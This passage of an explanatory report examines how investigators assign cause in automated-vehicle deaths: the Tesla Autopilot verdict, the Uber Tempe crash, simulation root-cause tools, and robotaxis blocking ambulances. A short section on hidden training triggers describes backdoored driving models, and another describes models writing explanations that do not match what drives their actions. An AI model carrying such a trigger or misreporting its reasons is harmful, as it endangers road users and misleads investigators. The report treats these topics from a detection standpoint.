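- Its emergency braking did not cover obstacles outside the car's lane.

McGee's history supported the criticism of driver monitoring. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla's systems had recorded this, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

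Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and he admitted he knew he had to watch the road and stop at signs himself. Tesla (2025) added in its post-trial motion that McGee had never read the owner's manual, so better warnings in it could not have helped.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes its share of that, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, but the jury still had to set his share of the fault to calculate Tesla's.

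The 33 per cent is a judgment about responsibility that no engineer could have measured from the logs. On the plaintiffs' account, the crash required both an inattentive driver and a system that let him stay inattentive. An engineer would call both causes but would have no physical basis for dividing them 67 to 33. An engineering finding would also identify which design choice led to the crash and explain how. The jury heard several theories, and Tesla argued in its motion that nothing in the record shows which one the jury accepted.

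Juries also work from different evidence. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises a ruling by Bloom that federal law bars NTSB board reports, including their factual sections, from civil lawsuits. So the jurors could not read the agency's reports on earlier Autopilot crashes. They heard a great deal about the missing snapshot, though it has no bearing on why the car failed to brake. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up" of data.

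Counterfactual replay could partly answer the question of cause. Engineers could feed the recorded approach to software with a wider emergency-braking function and see whether it would have stopped the car, but they could not replay McGee's decision to reach for his phone. Cummings and Moore both conceded that he might have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars that were not using it. But a driver may be less willing to bend down in a car that will not steer itself. As in the Toyota trial, the jury had to decide only what was probable.

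### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages, arguing that the evidence about the missing data had turned the jury against the company. In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups supported Tesla in July in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It argues that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake more often for threats that did not exist. This is a serious objection to the emergency-braking theory, but it does not apply to preventing drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

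The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to roughly $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

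## Tempe 2018: tracing a death to a driving decision

In the Key Largo case, the victims' lawyers obtained the car's crash data more than five years after the crash. Investigators had a much fuller record after a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. Uber was still developing the automated driving system it had installed in the car. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

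Uber gave investigators data and video covering the whole trip, and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Data from Volvo's recorders matched Uber's data on how the car had moved. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) could therefore describe, almost moment by moment, how the software responded to Herzberg.

### The last six seconds

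The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then handled each object in four steps:

1. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.
2. It assigned the object a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane.
3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict a path.
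4. It changed the car's speed or direction if the two paths crossed.

If an object's classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would not move.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
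| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane | Began slowing for a planned turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No reaction to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction to her |
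| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the system off |

The software first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead, early enough to stop. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had walked from the turning lanes into the left through lane, and her successive positions would have shown her moving towards the car's path. But the software kept reclassifying her, and each change erased those positions. Whenever a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along her lane, not across it.

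The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so continuously, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even though Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph before the emergency began. The system's data show that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who had only the car's speed might conclude that it had started to react to Herzberg.

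Uber had also restricted how the car could brake. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or required the braking to build up too quickly. It then held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision, not to soften the impact, and by then it was too late to prevent the collision.

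### Changing one thing at a time

The one-second delay looks like the obvious cause, but removing only the delay would probably have changed little. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. A car braking steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop:

- At the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 27 metres, so it would have hit her.
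- At 9 metres per second squared, which police found the car could manage on that road, it needed about 21 metres. That is just short enough on paper, but real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

Without the delay, the software would still have calculated that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, and its rules would still have prohibited hard braking. But Vasquez would have heard the alert a second earlier.

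If Uber had removed the delay and let the car brake hard to soften an impact, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the quicker build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. These are rough calculations from the NTSB's figures, and they ignore the extra time a slower car would have given her to get clear.

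Changes that took effect earlier would have made a bigger difference. Volvo and Uber each tested one by replaying the crash as if the change had been in place, and the NTSB calculated the effect of another.

| What changes | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | Volvo's simulation avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three | Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly |
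| Uber's software from September 2018 drives the car | Uber's simulation identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her | Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about |
| The operator watches the road | The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond | This describes a typical attentive driver, who might have reacted late |

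Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes worked, but there was also some independent evidence that they did. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's braking was off because Uber's car disabled it whenever the automated driving system was on. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which command would take priority. Volvo's braking then stayed on during tests.

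Any one of the three changes in the table would probably have prevented the death. A replay can therefore show that a factor mattered, but it cannot identify a single cause when several things each had to go wrong.

### What the operator was looking at

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down about six seconds before the impact and looking up again about one second before it. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

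Even this detailed record does not show what Vasquez was looking at, because her phone was outside the camera's view. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators log unusual events, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television program throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

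Her lawyers later gave a different explanation, reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had instead told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the seat. In either version she was not watching the road, so the physical cause is the same. But if she was reading work messages, Uber would seem to bear more of the blame for her distraction.

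Video can also mislead investigators about what a driver could have seen. In the recording from the car's forward-facing camera, Herzberg emerges from the darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found the road much easier to see than it is in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the test doesn't show how soon a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her.

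### The causes and the court case

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because of her phone, as the probable cause. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
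- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing closely enough.

The NTSB included the software's classification errors in its findings but not in its formal statement of cause. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes and focused on whether Uber had prepared for them. Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it had good reason to expect someone to do so.

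Uber had also removed some of the protection against such mistakes. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one operator, partly to run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the video. It did so mostly after somebody had reported a possible violation, and in less than a year it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

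Prosecutors reached different conclusions about the company and the operator. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She also warned that the collision video probably did not accurately show what had happened. She recommended an expert analysis of what the operator should have been able to see, and sent the case back.

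Local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and told the judge that a crash was not a question of "if but when", as NHPR reported.

The NTSB had recommended that Uber's self-driving unit finish building a formal safety management system. Another developer has since acquired the unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, and the agency closed the recommendation in April 2024.

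### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. People blame the human nearest to the accident, even if that person had little control over the system, instead of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

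Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on misleading readings in a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the equipment that started the accident.

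According to MIT Technology Review, coverage of Herzberg's death followed a similar course, with early headlines blaming Uber before the focus shifted to Vasquez within days. Vasquez was also the only person criminally convicted, although Uber's managers had decided to use one operator per car and not to check the cabin video regularly.

In *Death By Uber 4*, a self-published critique of the investigation, Green argues that nobody could have watched the same road attentively through the 73 laps Vasquez had completed, and that her distraction was the predictable result of the job Uber had given her. He finds it astonishing that the NTSB accepted the research on automation complacency and still named her as the probable cause. He attributes this to a tradition among safety agencies of using "probable cause" for the last event that could have prevented an accident and "contributing factor" for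 anything earlier. A machine's supervisor is almost always the last person who could have acted, so agencies that follow this convention will usually name the supervisor as the probable cause.

If Green is right about the convention, "probable cause" describes an event's place in the sequence, not its importance. But readers, including jurors and journalists, are likely to take it as a ranking of blame. Green makes a similar ranking when he argues that Herzberg was probably the major cause because she could have waited for a gap in the traffic. She could have, but Uber also chose to test an unfinished system on a public road where people sometimes cross.

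There is also a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, banned phone use and told operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. She could have taken control by braking or steering. She only had to look through the windscreen, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments. If she was watching a television show, she chose to be distracted and didn't just lose concentration.

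The crumple-zone argument is therefore more convincing about how people divided the blame than about whether Vasquez deserved any. People are bad at supervising reliable machines, which is a reason for a company to provide a second operator, attention alerts and automatic brakes, but it does not excuse an operator for starting a show. Green also doubts that every normal driver would have avoided Herzberg, which is a fair objection to treating the NTSB's calculation as certain. However, the agency said only that an attentive operator would *likely* have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

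### Finding the cause automatically

The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash. Companies that test driving software in simulators can produce more than a hundred crashes in two days, too many for people to investigate this way. So researchers have built tools that trace simulated crashes to decisions in the software.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for analyzing crash recordings from Apollo, driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning the car's route, and the modules send one another messages. The tool divides a recording of those messages into 0.08-second frames and discards those unrelated to the crash. It then checks the rest against safety rules drawn from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook. Finally, it examines a graph of the car's planned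 distance along the road against time, on which a steeper line means a higher speed, to find which decisions led to the collision.

One of its examples resembles the Tempe crash. The software failed to predict where another vehicle was going, and the car overtook a third vehicle at a junction. By the time the software predicted the path correctly, the car was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres away. The software then correctly decided to give way, but the car had no room to do so. An investigator who looked only at that last decision would find nothing wrong with it.

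The tool identified events that contributed to the crash in 103 of 110 simulated accidents. The other seven were minor scrapes. But it also found that the car had gone out of control in all 103, because every simulation took place in rain or snow. The tool lists what went wrong, and a person still has to decide which of those things mattered.

For a harder test, Sun and colleagues added one of eight known faults to the software and recorded 1,206 accidents. The tool identified the right fault in 1,064 of them, or 88 per cent. It was correct for 96 per cent of accidents caused by faults in predicting movement and 86 per cent of those caused by faults in planning. Planning faults were harder to identify because several related errors often occurred together.

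These results may not carry over to real crashes. The researchers tested the tool only on Apollo, and the artificial faults did not reflect those in real driving software. The tool may also fail when another vehicle hits the car from behind. In the fault test, the researchers counted an error as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. That rule could be misleading in a case like Tempe, where the software repeatedly erased Herzberg's tracking history, each time in an instant.

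### A red truck in a roundabout

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, use counterfactual replay instead. They tested their tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving Apollo and a research system called LAV. The tool works in four stages:

1. It recreates the accident in a simulator.
2. It changes the surroundings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. This identifies the object that triggered it.
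3. It compares the messages in the two runs to find the module whose behaviour changed first.
4. It restores the original surroundings and changes that module's settings until the accident disappears again.

The replay must stay close to the original until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the tool could prevent every crash by keeping the car still, which would not explain the accident.

In one example, LAV is driving through a roundabout when it suddenly stops, so that a vehicle behind might hit it. A red truck is ahead. LAV's camera software estimates the probability that the car should brake, for instance for a red light, and the car brakes if that probability is above 0.1. The truck looks enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. Replaying the scene with one change at a time separates the possible causes:

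| Red truck | Braking threshold | Maximum speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.1 | 35 km/h | The car stops |
| Removed | 0.1 | 35 km/h | The car drives through |
| Present | 0.1 | 50 km/h | The car stops |
| Present | 0.5 | 35 km/h | The car drives through |

The truck and the threshold both affect whether the stop happens, but the maximum speed does not. Feng and colleagues report in their summary of results that a smaller increase in the threshold, to 0.2, is enough to prevent the stop.

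This does not prove that the threshold was wrong, because an engineer could equally blame the camera software for confusing a truck with a traffic light and say that a higher threshold merely hides the error. In another type of accident, where LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, the tool had to raise the threshold to 0.9. A car that brakes only when it is 90 per cent sure might drive through a real red light. The researchers checked for new dangers by running 200 slightly altered scenes, and more trips succeeded with the changed settings than with the originals. They say that a person must still examine the setting to understand the accident, and that their tool can adjust a setting but not fix the underlying problem.

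The tool found a responsible setting for ten of the 12 accident types, and those ten account for 137 of the 144 accidents. In one of the remaining types, another vehicle hit the car from the side or behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered into a kerb or vegetation. No setting could prevent these seven accidents because the software lacked the necessary features.

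The same limitation would matter in Tempe. A search through the settings might find the limits on braking. But Uber had also designed its software to discard tracking history and without expecting people to cross away from crosswalks, and neither problem is a number that a tool can adjust. A search of the software also wouldn't reveal that Uber had stopped using a second operator.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and comparing the two runs to identify the right module reduced the number to search by about 86 per cent on average. Without that step, the tool could not find a responsible setting within 12 hours. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies generally keep data from real ones private, so researchers have had little chance to test such tools on an actual death.

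### When one network does all the driving

One part of the Tempe car's software passed its classification of Herzberg to another part, so investigators could see that the software had classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Some newer systems instead use one large neural network that takes in camera images and produces steering and speed commands, a design called end-to-end driving. The network learns from examples of driving and may never produce a list of objects or predicted paths. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in such a system their tool could still identify the object that triggered an accident but could not trace the accident to a module or setting.

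If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end network, the log might have contained only the images, the commands and the car's movements. Investigators would know that the car had not braked, but not whether the network had failed to detect Herzberg, misclassified her as something harmless or predicted that she would stop. They could edit the scene and run it again without the bicycle, with brighter clothing or with a crosswalk. If the car braked only when they removed the bicycle, they would know that the bicycle had affected its behaviour, but not why, or which training examples had led to that response.

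Engineers can try to recover some of the missing information by examining the network's internal activity, or by training it to report the objects it detects as well as to drive. These detections are useful evidence, but they do not prove that the driving decisions depended on them, because the network might detect a pedestrian correctly and still set the car's speed from other features of the image.

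Software updates create another problem, because a company can replace a network wirelessly and the new version may handle the same scene differently even if nobody intended the change. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 software avoided Herzberg, so someone who tested only that version would have concluded that Uber's system could handle the situation. The NTSB recorded the exact version in the car in March. With an end-to-end network, investigators need the same record plus a working copy of the network, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that no written description can replace.

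Even with the right version, a replay may not reproduce the crash. Tiny differences in the timing of camera images or in how a processor rounds its calculations can slightly change a command, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image. If investigators feed the original video to the network, the images stop matching the car's position as soon as the network steers differently. They need a simulator to generate new images, but the network may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones.

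Repeating the test many times can help show whether a change to the software matters. If the original software crashes in 90 of 100 replays and a version with one change crashes in five, the change almost certainly matters. But if the original crashes in only six of 100, a single safe run with the change is almost no evidence. Usually avoiding the crash doesn't clear the software either, since the death may have been one of its rare failures.

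Some driving models write an explanation of what they are doing, such as "slowing for a cyclist". A model can learn to write plausible explanations without using them to choose its speed, so the text is not a reliable substitute for the classification that end-to-end systems otherwise lack. Investigators should check an explanation against other evidence, much as the NTSB checked Vasquez's statement against the tablet's data. They could replay the scene without the cyclist. If the car slows just as much, the cyclist was probably not the reason.

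### Hidden triggers and tampering

Researchers have trained hidden triggers into experimental driving and robot models. Such a model behaves normally until a particular cue appears, then takes a harmful action chosen by the attacker. These triggers make tampering harder to rule out. If somebody planted one during training, the machine's software will still match the maker's copy, because both contain it. The model may also have passed its safety tests if none of them included the cue.

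An ordinary error can look like deliberate tampering. The red truck made LAV stop, and removing the truck made the problem disappear, but nobody had planted anything. The camera software had confused two red objects. Finding that an odd object set off a crash is therefore not enough to show that somebody intended it.

Investigators would need to find out, from evidence outside the car, where the training data came from, who could alter the data or the model, and whether earlier versions react to the same object. They could also test how specific the response is. A model that reacts only to a single unusual mark deserves more scrutiny than one that mistakes many red trucks for traffic lights, which is probably an ordinary weakness.

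If those checks find nothing, there is no evidence of tampering, though it remains possible. The experiments show that someone could plant a trigger, but they are no reason to suspect one in a particular death. The discarded tracking history, the braking rules and the operator's gaze explain the Tempe crash without a trigger.

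## Robotaxis that block emergency services

A robotaxi can contribute to a death without touching anyone, by blocking an ambulance. Investigators have no wreck or event data recording to examine, and the death certificate lists the injury or illness that prompted the emergency call. Companies have no crash to report to NHTSA, so most of the evidence comes from fire departments, police officers and bystanders' video.

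### San Francisco, August 2023

On the night of 14 August 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison Streets in San Francisco. Emergency crews arrived at about 10:45 p.m., according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*. Cruise robotaxis had stopped at the scene, on a four-lane, one-way street. The patient died in hospital, and the fire department reported that two Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance.

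Cruise denied the San Francisco Fire Department's claim that its robotaxis delayed an ambulance at a fatal accident. Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023) quotes the department's reports, and KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts* includes the company's reply. Cruise also gave its video to New York Times reporters for *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023).

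| Moment | Fire department's account | Cruise's account and video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crew loaded the patient | Two Cruise cars blocked the only open lanes; police tried to take manual control and failed | One car left when the light turned green; the other stayed in its lane to yield, and traffic passed on its right |
| Patient on board | The ambulance could not leave at first, and a police vehicle in another lane had to move | The ambulance left immediately |
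| About 90 seconds after loading | The delay, "no matter how minimal", contributed to a poor outcome | The ambulance passed the stopped Cruise car |
| Afterwards | The patient died about 20 to 30 minutes after reaching a hospital 2.4 miles away | Cruise moved the remaining car remotely |

If the video is complete, the fire department was wrong to say that two Cruise cars were in the way once the patient was on board. But the video doesn't prove Cruise's claim that its car "never impeded" the ambulance. Another ambulance had passed on the right, yet Silicon Republic said it was unclear whether the patient's ambulance could have got through as easily as the smaller vehicles did.

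The stopped car could have added at most 90 seconds of delay after the patient was loaded, and probably less, because a crew needs some time to secure a patient before driving off. That limit does not cover any delay in reaching the patient. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, told The New York Times that the problem was access to the patient, but her department complained in its written reports about leaving the scene. The entry on the case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, begins by stating that later reports cleared Cruise of fault. The video alone shows only that any delay after loading was short.

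Neither side appears to have published a medical finding on whether the patient could have survived with an earlier departure.

### The Austin shooting, March 2026

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, and also died. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, got in the way twice. The Austin Chronicle reports the sequence that officials gave to a city council meeting on 29 April:

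1. At 1:58 a.m. the first emergency call came in.
2. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route.
3. Minutes after that, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances but found four or five Waymos stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them.
4. Firefighters and police waved the cars on for several minutes, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

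Waymo said the car on Nueces Street had been trying to make a U-turn because the road ahead was blocked. A police officer got in and drove it away, which took about two minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) describes a bystander's video in which the officer tells the remote operator that the car has to move.

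The ambulance turned around, so its delay was the extra time the other route took, which may differ from those two minutes. The police chief said in Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) that officers and paramedics had reached the shooting within 57 seconds. Some patients were therefore already getting help. Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said he did not believe the incident had affected any patient's outcome. Officials repeated this about the Nueces Street blockage at the April meeting. The queue at Guadalupe held up several ambulances, apparently for longer, and its effect on patients would need a separate check.

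City staff expect robotaxi companies to draw an exclusion zone on the map that keeps their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. Waymo's zone that night was much smaller. Paige Ellis, a council member, said the zone started about half an hour after the dispatchers' request. Waymo replied that it had placed its first zones as soon as the city told it about the incident, then widened them as the city explained how serious it was. The timestamps on the dispatchers' sent messages and Waymo's received messages could show who was right.

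The exclusion zone matters because the cars are bad at following people's directions. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said officers had noticed since July 2023 that automated cars followed traffic lights more reliably than an officer's directions. San Francisco had complained of the same problem. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) says that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation work much faster than calling a company's remote staff. When a human driver blocks an ambulance by mistake, responders can usually wave the driver out of the way in seconds.

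### Other incidents and the cities' counts

In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. In late May 2026 a gas explosion killed people at an apartment building in Dallas, and a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). According to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written summary, the blockage lasted more than three minutes and a remote worker asked for the officer's identification before acting. Checking who is in the car is a sensible defence against theft, but it can delay emergency crews.

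The problem persisted into November. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco that month in which a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

San Francisco's fire department had counted more than 70 cases of automated vehicles interfering with its crews by August 2023. Austin's public dashboard listed 230 incidents of all kinds in early March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and 248 by the end of April. The two cities' totals cannot be compared, because Austin's includes collisions and near misses, and anyone can submit a report without the city verifying it. The rise in Austin's total after the shooting may partly reflect publicity. San Francisco's total covers only cases its crews recorded. In 2023 the companies did not disclose unexpected stops, so the city did not know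 how many had occurred.

### NHTSA's demand

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) cites cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It gives no dates or places and names no company (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

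Morrison called the failure a "functional insufficiency", which in engineering means that a design cannot handle a situation even though nothing has broken. He also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This makes it harder for a company to treat each blockage as an isolated software error.

He asked developers to put resources into the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month. He mentioned NHTSA's enforcement powers, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter is not binding and sets no standard. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does over similar concerns, and that Waymo declined to comment. Neither NHTSA nor the developers appear to have published what they discussed at the meetings.

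Waymo had answered Austin in a similar way. It sent nobody to the April council meeting, but said it had given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account of the shooting and would improve its emergency procedures. It also told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than other drivers, which may be true, but crash rates do not include incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance.

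Officials in Austin and San Francisco doubt that the fixes are working. They told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo's behaviour around emergencies had improved and then got worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on a WIRED report. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, recalled its software because a car could drive into heavy smoke at a fire scene, according to the newsletter *Mid-Summer News*.

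Companies could also answer calls faster or employ more people to take them. An inquiry by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) found that rules and qualifications for remote operators vary widely between companies.

Human drivers who obstruct an ambulance can be fined or jailed, but cities have little power over driverless cars. In Texas, only the state can regulate automated vehicles, and it is now introducing licences and compulsory emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A San Francisco supervisor wants to fine robotaxi companies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

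### Why one death can rarely be attributed

To blame a death on a blockage, an investigator has to know when the ambulance would otherwise have arrived and whether the patient would then have lived. Good records can be enough to work out the arrival time, but the investigator can usually only estimate the probability of survival, because many patients die even when help comes quickly.

Cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, is the easiest example because researchers have measured how fast the chance of survival falls. Larsen and colleagues published a simple formula in *Predicting Survival From Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (1993), based on patients in King County, Washington, whose hearts had gone into a rhythm that an electric shock can correct:

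Survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × minutes to CPR − 1.1 × minutes to the shock − 2.1 × minutes to advanced care

All times are counted from the collapse. If nobody helps until the ambulance crew arrives, and the crew then provides all three treatments at once, each minute of waiting lowers the chance of survival by 2.3 + 1.1 + 2.1 = 5.5 percentage points. If a bystander starts CPR after two minutes, each further minute of waiting for the ambulance lowers it by only 3.2 points.

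| | Crew starts treatment at 8 minutes | Crew starts at 10 minutes | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CPR before the crew arrives | 23% survive | 12% survive | 11 points |
| Bystander starts CPR at 2 minutes | 37% survive | 30% survive | About 6 points |

A two-minute delay therefore roughly halves the chance of survival for a patient who gets no CPR. Of 100 such patients, 77 would die without the delay and 88 with it. The delay kills 11 people, but nobody can tell which 11 of the 88 they are. The chance that the delay caused a particular death is 11 in 88, or one in eight.

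A civil court normally requires proof that the blockage "more likely than not" caused the death. A one-in-eight chance falls far short of that, so all 88 families could lose. They could lose even if the ambulance never arrived, because these patients had only a 23 per cent chance of surviving without the blockage, which would therefore account for only 23 deaths in 100. Some US states do allow claims for a lost chance of survival, mostly against doctors.

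### Expected deaths over many delays

The same figures are more useful for estimating deaths across a large number of delays. Suppose, for illustration, that robotaxis delay 1,000 ambulances by two minutes each, and that one in 100 of those ambulances is on its way to a cardiac arrest of this kind. Ten patients would each lose 11 percentage points of their chance of survival, so the expected number of extra deaths would be 10 × 0.11, or about 1.1. With bystander CPR, it would be about 0.6.

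For San Francisco's 70 cases, the calculation gives about 0.08 expected deaths, or roughly a one in 13 chance of a death. That is probably too high for cardiac arrests, because many of the cases did not involve an ambulance on its way to a patient. A city could therefore record dozens of blockages without a death, which would not show that blockages are harmless. Expected deaths increase with the number of delays, which will probably rise as fleets expand unless the companies fix the problem.

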